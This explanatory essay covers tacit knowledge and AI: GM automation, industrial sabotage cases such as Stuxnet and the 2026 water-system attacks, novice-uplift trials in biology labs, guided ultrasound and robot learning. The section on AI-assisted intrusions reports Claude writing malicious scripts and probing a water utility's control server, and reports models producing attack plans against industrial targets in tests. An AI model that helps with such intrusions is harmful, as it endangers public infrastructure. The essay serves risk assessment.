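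By 2001, however, the plant had more than 1,100 robots, about four times as many as GM had planned in 1985, Automotive Design & Production reported. Labour per car fell from 43.1 hours in 1999 to 30.4 in the first nine months of 2001. Some of that drop was probably recovery from a difficult start, because the plant had begun building a new model in 1999. Managers attributed the improvement to better problem-solving and simple devices such as lighted buttons that showed workers which part to pick up. Those devices put know-how into the equipment, as the adjusted tools did at the car plant that Levitt and colleagues studied.

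The plant is now called Factory Zero and builds electric trucks. Weber's *Robots Cause a Ruckus in the Motor City* (2026) reports that GM installed more than 50 robots there in June 2026 to attach components to vehicles. These are collaborative robots, which can work safely beside people. Hoodline's *Robots Roll Into GM’s Factory Zero as Laid-Off Detroit Workers Boil* (2026) says they are used in trim and assembly, the kind of work Tesla had found hardest to automate. The autoworkers' union objected because GM had recently laid off more than 1,000 people at the plant.

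GM says it is also testing an AI system at the plant that checks every weld on every car body as the line runs, whereas inspectors used to check four parts a shift. Its description does not cover how many bad welds the system catches or how often it stops the line for a good one. Weber adds that many companies are investing in humanoid robots for factories, but investment is a poor guide to output. By 1986, after five years of heavy spending on automation, GM had become the American car industry's highest-cost producer. Hours per car, defects and time lost to stoppages would be better measures of what humanoids add, provided the hours include those of the technicians who look after them.

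## Sabotage of industrial plants

At Hamtramck, GM learned what its drawings had missed by asking the people who worked there. A saboteur needs to know many of the same things but usually can't ask. Breaking into a plant's computers may give an intruder data and control of some equipment, but causing a chosen physical effect also requires knowing how that plant is built, how its staff run it and what protects it when something goes wrong. All of these can differ between two plants with identical machines, and much of this information isn't in any public document.

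Sabotage requires no robot or factory, so an AI system that is good at computer work could attempt it without most of the know-how that shipyards and chip factories depend on.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. Security researchers discovered it in June 2010. Most analysts believe the United States and Israel made it, though neither has officially said so. In a chapter on the attack, Morton describes it as the centrepiece of a covert American campaign against Iran.

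Much of what the public knows about Stuxnet's purpose comes from Ralph Langner, a German consultant. According to *Stuxnet and Its Hidden Lessons* (Singer, 2015), Langner and his team had advised on the safety of large computer installations since 1988, specialising in industrial control systems. They had a complete copy of the software, but analysing it still took them three years. *Researcher offers new perspective on Stuxnet-wielding sabotage program* (Help Net Security) reports his explanation that nobody can understand the attack without knowing the state of the plant's computers, controls and physical equipment at the time. So even specialists who had the whole program needed to reconstruct the plant to work out what the program was for.

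Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, concluded that Stuxnet contained two quite different attacks, a complex early one and a simpler later one. Both targeted a single plant. Stuxnet spread to computers in many countries, but there are no confirmed reports of it damaging equipment anywhere else.

Stuxnet's precision took a lot of work. The security company Symantec estimated that five to ten core developers spent about six months writing the main version, not counting managers and testers, and that they would have needed a copy of the plant's control equipment for testing. Symantec later found signs that work on an earlier version had begun by 2005, about four years before the best-known damage. The New York Times reported in 2011 that Israel had tested the software on centrifuges like Iran's at its Dimona nuclear site. If that is right, the attackers had to own a small part of the kind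 of plant they wanted to damage. They also needed someone to tell them how Natanz was laid out, since they could not have learned that through programming skill.

Stuxnet had a modest effect on enrichment. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group that follows nuclear programmes, examined whether Stuxnet could explain why Iran replaced about 1,000 of the nearly 9,000 centrifuges installed at Natanz in late 2009 and early 2010. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency told the institute that up to 10 per cent could fail in a normal year, so the plant might have lost roughly as many in a bad year without any attack. The plant's designers had made broken centrifuges quick to replace. Output of enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010 and stayed at the higher level in the following months.

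Output was still far below the centrifuges' design capacity, so Stuxnet may have prevented a larger increase. The attackers may also have held back to avoid discovery, in which case the small effect is weak evidence of what they could have done. Langner thinks they switched to the simpler attack because their aims had changed, not because they had reached the limits of their knowledge.

The political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) that cyber weapons favour states which are already powerful, contrary to the popular view that they help the weak against the strong, because turning access to a computer into a working weapon is so complicated. He also argued that defence is easier than people assume. Stuxnet is good evidence that a precise, hidden attack on a guarded plant was expensive in the 2000s, but much of the expense came from secrecy and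 precision, so it is poor evidence about the cost of a clumsy attack on a badly defended plant.

### Power cuts in Ukraine and a shutdown in Saudi Arabia

Attackers have since caused physical effects at other sites, with less precision. McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, attributes to Russia a series of cyberattacks on Ukraine's power grid that began in 2015. An attack in December 2015 cut power to about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. The intruders had been inside the utilities' networks for months, which gave them time to learn how the systems worked. Staff restored power by going to the substations and working the switches by hand.

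A year later, attackers using purpose-built software cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at the industrial security company Dragos, argued in a 2019 reassessment that they had intended much longer-lasting damage and that mistakes in the software had prevented it. Some of these mistakes look like ordinary programming errors. Attackers can correct such errors before the next attempt, so they protect a plant less reliably than the attackers' lack of site knowledge does.

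In the 2017 attack known as Triton, intruders tampered with a Saudi petrochemical plant's safety system, which shuts equipment down before conditions become dangerous. The system detected a fault and safely shut down part of the plant. The security company FireEye investigated and judged that the attackers had caused the shutdown by accident while preparing to do physical damage. Nobody was hurt, and the shutdown led the plant's owners to discover the intrusion.

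In each case, outsiders inferred what the attackers had wanted. An analyst who finds that a complicated program had a limited effect may assume too readily that the attackers intended more. But the Saudi case does show that a saboteur whose attempt fails may lose access to the plant, and that the owners will probably change whatever the attempt exposed. The makers of Fogbank did not have this difficulty, because they could always try another batch.

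A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a plan depends on 20 separate facts about a plant, and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of being right about each. If the errors are independent, the chance of being right about all 20 is only

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

A builder with the same 20 beliefs would find the mistakes one at a time and correct them.

### What stolen files contain

An intruder can steal much of the site knowledge that outsiders lack, because plants keep drawings, equipment lists and controller programs on their computers. This knowledge is explicit but unpublished. In Collins's terms it is relational tacit knowledge at most, since only secrecy keeps it from outsiders.

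On 30 November 2026 the security company Palo Alto Networks and the controller maker Siemens described intrusions at American water utilities and British energy companies by a group that US agencies link to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. YAC News' *Iran-linked hackers target U.S. water and UK energy infrastructure* (2026) reports that the researchers found 18 months of preparation. The group had copied files containing the plants' control programs and altered some safety functions. The researchers called the changes a serious physical risk but documented no physical damage in either country. McLaughlin also mentions Volt Typhoon, a group linked to China that has hidden inside American infrastructure for years. Intruders with that much time can learn a great deal about a site.

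The files still have gaps. A drawing shows a pump but not that the crew has stopped trusting it, and the night shift may not follow the written emergency procedure. Plants also change faster than their paperwork, a problem Soviet laboratories had with their written procedures. An attacker may not need the missing knowledge to stop a pump, but would need some of it to predict what happens afterwards, because the staff and safety equipment will react.

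### Disruption with little site knowledge

Attackers who will settle for any disruption can avoid most of the tacit-knowledge problem. In late July 2026, attacks disrupted water systems across the United States, and officials and security experts suspected Iran. Musheno's *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (2026) describes the attacks as months in the making. The counts reproduced in Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) add up to 55 attacks in nine states, 36 of them in Minnesota. According to McLaughlin, the attackers seem to have picked poorly protected devices exposed to the internet, choosing targets more for their weakness than their importance.

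The pump stopped at the treatment plant in Braham, a Minnesota town of about 1,700 people. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that staff restarted the plant within about 90 minutes, while the town drew on its water tower. The worst case was in Georgia, where attackers locked operators out of a pump station and water pressure fell. Straight Arrow's *12 states, 100 towns* reports that at least one boil-water advisory affected hundreds of thousands of customers. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, also lists flooding among the effects but says officials found no evidence that drinking water had become unsafe.

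A small British power plant was offline for four days after a cyberattack, according to a Telegraph report summarised in *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* (Stan, 2026). The national electricity supply was unaffected. Nobody has published which equipment the attackers reached, so it isn't clear whether they stopped the plant or its owners shut it down as a precaution.

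These incidents show that an attacker can cause real trouble without studying each site closely. Small Wars Journal notes that analysts disagree about whether the attackers were holding back as a warning or had done about as much as they could. Rob Lee, the head of Dragos, told McLaughlin he couldn't recall so many targets suffering operational effects at once. The attackers reached that scale by repeating a simple attack against many similar devices, and software is good at such repetition. The need for local knowledge is therefore a poor defence against widespread minor disruption, though it may prevent most attackers from achieving a specific, severe result.

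### Intrusions that used AI

In January 2026 an unknown intruder got into the office network of a water utility serving Monterrey, Mexico. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 files recovered from the operation, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. Anthropic's Claude did most of the technical work, while OpenAI's models processed the stolen data. The intruder had shown no real knowledge of industrial systems and no earlier interest in attacking them. But within hours Claude had identified a server linking the office network to the plant's control systems and judged it an important target. Claude went through the manufacturer's documentation and tried to get into the server, but failed. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder ever reached the controls.

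Dragos concluded that the models added no new ability to attack industrial equipment but made such equipment easier for an ordinary intruder to find and understand. The case is strong evidence that AI can replace the general expertise found in manuals, but it offers almost no evidence about site knowledge, because the intruder was stopped before needing it.

American agencies reported something similar in August, warning that unidentified attackers were using AI-written scripts against a common family of industrial controllers (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*). The agencies said AI had dramatically reduced the expertise and time needed to write such tools, and described the activity as reconnaissance and preparation for later effects.

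The warning came three weeks after the water attacks and concerned a type of device that had played a key part in them, according to *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026). None of these accounts establishes that AI helped the people who disrupted the water systems, though it may well have. The November findings about the Iranian-linked group describe people working the equipment by hand and don't mention AI. As of early December 2026, no public report had firmly connected the AI-assisted intrusions aimed at industrial sites to the physical disruptions. The lack of such a report is weak reassurance, since investigators often can't tell who or what wrote a script, and many victims publish nothing.

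Tests suggest that the best models can now plan attacks without much difficulty. The security company Frenos gave ten unnamed models information about imaginary or potential industrial targets and asked them for complete attack plans. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that three of the models succeeded in about 90 per cent of attempts. Three others that Frenos regarded as frontier models succeeded in only 18 to 32 per cent, and the best American model with downloadable weights in 5 per cent. Low scores may partly reflect refusals to help. Frenos sells security services, so it gains from concern about attacks, but its staff also said that their setup was fairly simple and that a better one might have raised the scores.

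The models in this test were given site information that real attackers have to obtain, and their plans were not tested on a running plant. The three physicists at Livermore similarly designed a credible bomb on paper but never had to build it. Putting a plan into practice can be much easier for sabotage, however, because the plant already exists and the attacker only has to disturb it.

AI probably saves attackers the most time in studying stolen documents. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin that attackers used to need the device itself, or long study of technical manuals, to target it successfully. A model can read those manuals and a plant's own files much faster. Harry Thomas of Frenos noted that AI has no trouble with patience, which matters when intruders must spend months learning a site unnoticed. But faster reading would not reveal what the files omit,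 and testing a guess on the live plant would still risk discovery.

Defenders have an advantage because they can ask the staff and inspect the equipment. Vanderbilt University is working with a US military research agency to train AI agents that defend water systems in real time. Local know-how also helps after a successful attack. Braham's workers restored the flow by taking manual control of the pump, as Ukrainian crews had done at their substations. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association has kept remotely controlled technology out of his system because he thinks securing it would take too much time, money and expertise. A utility that automates fully and lets its experienced operators go would save on wages, but its next outage could last much longer than 90 minutes.

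## Untrained people doing skilled work with AI help

If AI could make newcomers as good as experienced operators, a water utility would risk less by letting its experienced operators go. The same possibility worries people who study biological weapons, because a lack of laboratory skill may stop many would-be attackers. Researchers have recently begun to test how far AI can replace training by giving novices a hard practical task and letting only some of them use AI. Psychologists have studied for much longer why people normally need years to become good at such work.

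### Why skill takes people years

In 1959 the psychologist E.R.F.W. Crossman published data on workers who operated cigar-making machines. They kept getting faster for about two years, or roughly three million cigars, and levelled off only as they neared the machines' top speed. Psychologists call this pattern the power law of practice. It is Wright's law applied to one person instead of a factory, so each doubling of practice cuts the time per attempt by the same percentage. Someone who practises at a steady rate would improve by the same percentage during the second week as during the whole second year. According to *Non-random Deviations from the Power Law of Practice* (2009), most researchers in the field accept the law, and they have studied tasks as different as sorting cards and proving geometry theorems.

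Researchers dispute the exact shape of the curve. *Refining the Law of Practice* found that a delayed exponential fitted most types of experiment better than a power law. Under that formula, people improve slowly at first, then close a fixed share of the remaining gap to their limit with each attempt, so they approach that limit sooner than the power law implies. Both formulas describe how fast someone performs a repeated task, not whether they know which task to do.

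Chess players show how people acquire tacit judgement. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to set it up from memory. A master correctly placed about 16 of some two dozen pieces, and a beginner about four. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master did no better than the beginner. He had remembered more of the real position because he recognised familiar groups of pieces, not because his memory was better in general. Chase and Simon estimated that a master knows tens of thousands of these groups. They tested only three players, and later studies found that masters keep a small advantage even on random boards, but the main finding has held up.

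Skill of this kind can be very narrow. In Nautilus, the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson described training a student called Steve to repeat strings of digits. After four hour-long sessions, Steve thought he had reached his limit at eight or nine digits. With more than 200 hours of practice, he got to about 80, mainly by turning groups of digits into running times, which he knew well as a keen runner. When the researchers switched to letters, he could remember only about six.

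Ericsson and two colleagues argued in *The Role of Deliberate Practice* that people improve little through experience alone, and more through exercises that target a particular weakness and give prompt feedback. The best violin students in their study had practised alone for about 7,400 hours by the age of 18, compared with about 3,400 for students training to be music teachers. Ericsson (2006) later argued that such practice also changes how experts carry out a task.

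Practice explains less of the difference in people's performance than the study of violinists suggests. Brooke Macnamara and two colleagues combined 88 studies in 2014 and found that deliberate practice accounted for 26 per cent of the variation in performance in games, 21 per cent in music, 18 per cent in sport and less than 1 per cent in professions. Ericsson objected that many of the studies had counted practice that was not deliberate. Practice can also be necessary even when it explains little of the variation. If every surgeon has trained for ten years, the amount of training cannot explain why some are better than others, but nobody could operate without it.

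Some experience also teaches very little. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed in 2009 on when to trust it. The situation must contain regular clues to what will happen next, and the expert must have had enough practice, with clear feedback, to learn them. Firefighters often meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts do not, even when they feel confident.

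### Movements learned in weeks, judgement learned in years

Laboratory work combines movements that give immediate feedback with decisions whose results may take weeks to appear. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) estimate how long a beginner needs to learn each kind of skill. They work at SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks.

| Skill | Time to learn |
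|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

These are the opinions of scientists with about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, not measurements. But the order is what the psychology would predict. A beginner who draws up the wrong amount of liquid can find out at once by weighing it. When an experiment fails after three weeks, there may be dozens of possible causes and only one result to learn from.

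The table also shows that how hard a skill is to put into words differs from how long it takes to learn. Manual technique is mostly somatic tacit knowledge, which Collins thinks people cannot get from written instructions, yet beginners pick it up within weeks by trying. Much of what experts know about unusual failures could be written down if somebody asked the right question. An AI assistant could therefore help most by supplying the judgement while the beginner practises the movements.

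### Help at a desk

Researchers call the improvement people get from AI "uplift", and have measured it most often on tasks that need only a computer. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The participants worked on eight sets of hard biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several leading models from 2025, and the others had only the internet.

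Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four question sets that both groups attempted. This comparison slightly favours the novices, because the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did using them, so the novices were not getting the models' full benefit.

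The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a similar gain in planning. Non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a demanding laboratory procedure, compared with a group using the internet alone. This is a smaller gain than 4.7 times the success rate. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the rate in the AI group would have been 54 per cent.

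AI also helps beginners with ordinary desk work. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* describes a randomized experiment with more than 1,000 students, in which access to ChatGPT narrowed the gap between novices and experts on a realistic university assignment. But in all these studies, the work ended with an answer on a screen rather than a physical product.

### Help in a laboratory

A trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory was among the first to test novices in a wet lab, where people handle liquids, cells and other biological materials. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no wet-lab experience to carry out a common three-day procedure. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet.

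Three people with AI and one without it finished on their first attempt. After a second attempt the totals were four and three, and a final test confirmed that three people with AI and two without had made the right product. Chance could easily explain these differences. If AI had made no difference, at least three of the four first-attempt successes would fall in the AI group about 26 per cent of the time. Experts also gave hints to people who were stuck, which may have helped the internet group catch up.

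The observers learned more from watching than from the scores. In preparation, they had tried a version of ChatGPT that could talk and see through a camera. Volunteers found it distracting, and its instructions often included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to avoid this mistake, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, run for the research nonprofit Active Site. It randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to a group with AI or one with only the internet. Each person could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The AI group had the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

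Three of the five tasks formed a core sequence that stands in for work of concern to biosecurity experts. The organisers told participants only what result to produce, leaving them to find a method, choose supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. The scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The percentages below for individual tasks come from a summary by Active Site.

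| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembly (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row is the trial's main measure, on which four people succeeded with AI and five without. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

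Other measures favoured AI. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and more of the AI group completed the step in 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who fails an early step usually misses the later ones too. In cell culture, the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Together, the results are good evidence against a very large effect, but a useful one is still possible.

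More than half of the trial's internet group managed cell culture without a teacher. Hong and colleagues had expected it to be difficult because people usually learn from a mentor how to keep things sterile and judge by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows movements that text can only describe.

Experts in the field overestimated how well the novices would do. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast the results before they were known. The median forecast for completing all three core tasks was 12 per cent with the internet and 27 per cent with AI. Virologists, who knew the work best, were the least accurate, at 30 and 40 per cent. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, were the most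 accurate, at about 8 and 16 per cent. The virologists may have forgotten how much they had to learn before the work seemed easy, though only 17 of them took part.

The trial cost $1.9 million, according to one of its senior researchers, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. A team of four took more than a year to set it up, and AI companies released four new leading models while it was running. By late 2026 the models in the trial were far behind the best available, so its results describe what AI help was like in mid-2025.

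### Bad advice and unpractised hands

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines whether a lack of hands-on skill explains novices' low success rate on the assembly task. The team, from SecureBio and RAND, read the AI group's laboratory notebooks and its conversations with the models.

Before any practical work, participants had to choose which components to combine and what method to use, and they could do both on a computer. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 got far enough to request supplies, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of those 56 (21 per cent) went on to succeed, which made the practical work look like the main obstacle.

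But the notebooks showed that many people had requested the right components along with others, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used a wrong combination and another four used a wrong method. Of the remaining 29, whose plans could have worked, 12 (41 per cent) succeeded. Of the 48 people who reached the task and failed, 31 had a bad plan and 17 had a good one.

The conversations showed that the models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the consequential mistakes and handled badly written questions better. If a newer model had given all 60 people a sound plan and 41 per cent of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 (32 per cent) would have completed the task, compared with 18 per cent of the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who found a good plan in 2025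 may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

So a large part of the failure came from missing explicit knowledge, which better models can supply. Tacit knowledge still mattered. More than half of the people with a good plan failed anyway, because of poor technique, some other mistake or lack of time, and an experienced scientist would have been more likely to notice that the advice was wrong. Models that make fewer mistakes reduce the need for that judgement. Companies have also begun to test how well models themselves interpret messy laboratory results, as in OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*.

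Participants also had to know what to tell the models. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, so the models had only a beginner's descriptions of their experiments to work from. A beginner may leave out the detail that matters. This is Collins's problem of mismatched salience, except that here the learner fails to inform the expert. Yet neither uploading more images nor using AI more predicted success at cell culture. In the UK AI Security Institute's own studies, however, novices who consulted the model more during an experiment were more likely to succeed. Neither pattern proves much, because people may ask more questions when they are keen or when they are in trouble.

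Working scientists tend to doubt that AI can replace their practical judgement. In *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 hands-on researchers, mostly at their benches and field sites. The participants preferred AI that would monitor experiments, organise laboratory records or do chores. Hou and colleagues give the example of a nuclear physicist who handles delicate fuel capsules by feel, which a camera cannot record. Most of the 12 were thinking of chatbots, so their doubts are weak evidence about later systems. But better advice would be of limited help with a job like handling the capsules.

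### The dispute over biosecurity

Whether AI can make up for missing skill matters most to people trying to prevent biological attacks. Brent and McKelvey argue in the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier creates a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemistry to build a bomb. They also report conversations in which three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance for a demanding biological procedure.

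The Norwegian case shows that determined amateurs can sometimes succeed at difficult practical work. It is weaker evidence of how often they succeed, because amateurs who fail rarely become famous, and chemistry and biology may differ in how well they tolerate mistakes. The conversations show that the models could describe the work, but the Active Site trial suggests that a novice with a good description may still not get far.

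Jia and colleagues argue more narrowly that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, though they accept that expert judgement takes years to acquire. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and thousands of students compete each year to engineer new biological systems. Many procedures also tolerate a fair number of mistakes. Most of these students had teachers, however, while the Active Site participants worked alone and rarely completed the core sequence. But each participant had only 156 hours, about a month of full-time work, and a determined group could keep trying for much longer.

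Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, whose earlier research stressed how badly past weapons programmes managed knowledge, argues that tacit knowledge remains a barrier in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, published in a Georgetown University journal. In her view, AI instructions are explicit knowledge, just like other written instructions. Novices cannot tell whether they are correct, and even correct instructions need adapting to local equipment and conditions. A Soviet plant, for example, needed five years to produce a weapon designed elsewhere, despite having extensive written procedures.

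She also objects to treating tacit knowledge as a set of tips that someone could write down. Some of it belongs to individuals, some to teams and some to the way an organization works, so no single person has all of it. She thinks most assessments of AI look only at the early stages of making a weapon and ignore the difficulty of making the later stages work together.

Novices in the trial followed bad advice without noticing, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would expect. But more than half of them learned cell culture without a teacher, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such skills always require long work beside an expert. Better models weaken her argument about bad advice, but not her argument about teams and organizations.

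Much of the remaining disagreement is about what an attacker would need to do. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley draws on state programmes that wanted reliable weapons in quantity, while Jia and colleagues consider an attacker who would accept much less. The same distinction matters for sabotage. The Active Site trial cannot settle the question for either kind of attacker. Its participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did a simplified version of some of the work and were tested on each task separately, so a real project would be harder in those ways.

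The forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed lowered their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent after seeing the results. They expected 7 per cent of novices with AI to complete the core tasks in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. These forecasts may prove too low, since they came before the finding that so many people had failed because of bad plans. Active Site plans a new study of novices for 2026, according to *Active Site*, a MATS notice for research trainees.

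All these trials tested beginners. People with a year or two of training might gain more from AI, because they already have the basic technique and can spot some of the AI's mistakes. The METR article calls for trials with expert teams but warns that they will be much harder to run, partly because there is no agreed measure of success for new research.

### Nurses guided by software

Heart ultrasound is a clearer success. To take a useful image, an operator has to place a probe on the chest, then tilt and turn it by small amounts while watching the screen. Specialists called sonographers normally train for years to do this well. In 2021 Akhil Narang and colleagues published a trial in which eight nurses with no ultrasound experience took useful images with help from software. The developers had trained the software on examples linking movements of the probe to changes in the image, so it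 could show a nurse which way to move the probe and how good the image was.

Each nurse scanned 30 patients, and expert cardiologists judged the images without knowing who had taken them. The images were good enough to assess the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber in 98.8 per cent of the 240 patients, and the size of the right ventricle, which is harder to see, in 92.5 per cent. The trial had no group of nurses working without the software, so it does not show exactly how much the software added. The nurses took images only for a limited check, and doctors still interpreted them.

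In 2025 Cristiana Baloescu and colleagues reported a trial in which health workers without expertise in lung ultrasound, guided by similar software, took images of diagnostic quality in about 98 per cent of 176 patients, roughly as often as experts. A 2024 trial led by Jeffrey Stringer in Zambia and the United States tested a method that needed little skill. People with no ultrasound training swept a cheap probe across a pregnant woman's abdomen in a fixed pattern, without looking for any particular view, and software estimated the age of the pregnancy from the recording. The software's average error was 3.2 days, compared with 3.0 days for trained sonographers using standard equipment.

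The nurses did so much better than the laboratory novices partly because their task was narrower. They also got feedback within a second, whereas a laboratory novice might wait days to learn that something had gone wrong. The software worked from exactly what the nurse saw, so it did not depend on her knowing which details to report. Connecting a model directly to cameras and instruments could provide some of these advantages in a laboratory. Cells would still take just as long to grow, but the model could detect a mistake before the novice had lost a week.

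Stringer's trial also shows that engineers can sometimes remove the need for a skill instead of teaching it, since people could use the software without becoming sonographers. Laboratories did something similar when they bought machines for copying DNA.

People who do well with AI help may not become skilled themselves. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) tested this with a board game scored by the number of discs a player has on a 64-square board. Players with AI help averaged 27.3 discs, against 21.5 for those without. When the players who had been helped then played without AI, they averaged only about a quarter of a disc more than the others, a difference that could easily have been chance. A short experiment with a game is very different from months on a hospital ward, where a nurse who sees hundreds of guided scans may well pick up the movements.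 But a hospital that wanted its nurses to manage when the software failed would have to give them practice without it.

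## Robots learning manual work

The software in the ultrasound trials gave nurses directions for moving a probe. The nurses did not need instructions for holding the probe or keeping it pressed against the skin, because people learn that kind of control in childhood. A robot doing the same scan would have to learn that control too, and roboticists have usually found such ordinary skills harder to build than expert judgement.

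In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. This observation is known as Moravec's paradox. Physical Intelligence, a company that trains robots, gives the example of a machine that can easily play chess but has great trouble picking up a chess piece.

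Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have sensed and moved for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to refine these abilities. Abstract reasoning is recent, perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people do it slowly and with effort. Picking up a cup feels easy because the brain controls the movement mostly outside awareness, which is also why people struggle to explain how they do it. In Collins's terms, this is somatic tacit knowledge. The explanation is plausible, but the age of a skill does not reliably predict how hard it is for a machine. Walking is much older than the skilled use of hands, yet robots got good at walking first.

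### How robots learn movements

Most industrial robots, including those in car plants, repeat movements that engineers have programmed. To teach a robot a less predictable task, engineers often start with teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through the task while a computer records the camera images and the movements. They then train a neural network to predict the operator's next movement from the images, a method called imitation learning. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist Benjie Holson says the operator repeats a task hundreds of times. Because the network learns from these demonstrations, it can learn skills that the operator could not describe.

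Imitation has a weakness that gets worse in longer tasks. Demonstrations mostly show the task going well, so a robot that drifts off course meets situations for which it has no examples, and its next movement is likely to be worse. Suppose the chance of a first mistake is ε at each of T steps, and every step after that mistake is wrong. The expected number of wrong steps is then about

εT²/2

If a robot has a 0.1 per cent chance of making a mistake at each step, and every step after a mistake is also wrong, it will average about 5 wrong steps in a task of 100 steps and nearly 20 in a task of 200. If it recovered from each mistake immediately, it would average only 0.1 wrong steps in the shorter task and 0.2 in the longer one. To teach robots to recover, engineers also record people correcting a robot that has made a mistake.

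In reinforcement learning, the robot tries movements and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring movements more likely. This can take millions of attempts, so engineers usually run it in simulation, where thousands of copies of the robot can practise at once and nothing breaks. They randomly vary the simulated friction and weights so that the skill still works when the real values differ slightly. Simulators model feet on a floor well but are less accurate for cloth, liquids and fingers sliding over an object.

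Engineers can also train robots on data from people who are not steering a robot, by filming them or recording their movements with sensors. Figure said it had used more than 1,000 hours of human motion data and reinforcement learning in simulation to train a robot to load a dishwasher, according to Futurism.

Since 2023 many companies have built these methods on top of language models. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, traces this to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. Google started with a model trained on text and images, then trained it on 130,000 robot demonstrations to output positions and rotations for a robot's gripper, making it a vision-language-action model. The largest version could give only one to three commands a second, too slow for much manual work.

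### The missing movement data

Language models learned from text that people had already written for one another. Almost nobody records the joint angles and forces of ordinary manual work, so robot companies have to pay for most of their data. Videos of people working are plentiful, but they don't record these forces, and human hands move differently from a robot's.

The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg put a size on the shortage in *Good old-fashioned engineering can close the 100,000-year "data gap" in robotics* (2025). He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text behind a large language model, and robots had nothing comparable to learn from. That is about 876 million hours. A fleet of 10,000 robots, each working 20 hours a day, would collect

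10,000 × 20 × 365 ≈ 73 million hours a year

so it would need 12 years to reach the same total. A fleet of 120,000 robots would need one year. If people steered the robots throughout and earned $20 an hour, their wages would come to about $17.5 billion, which the largest technology companies could afford.

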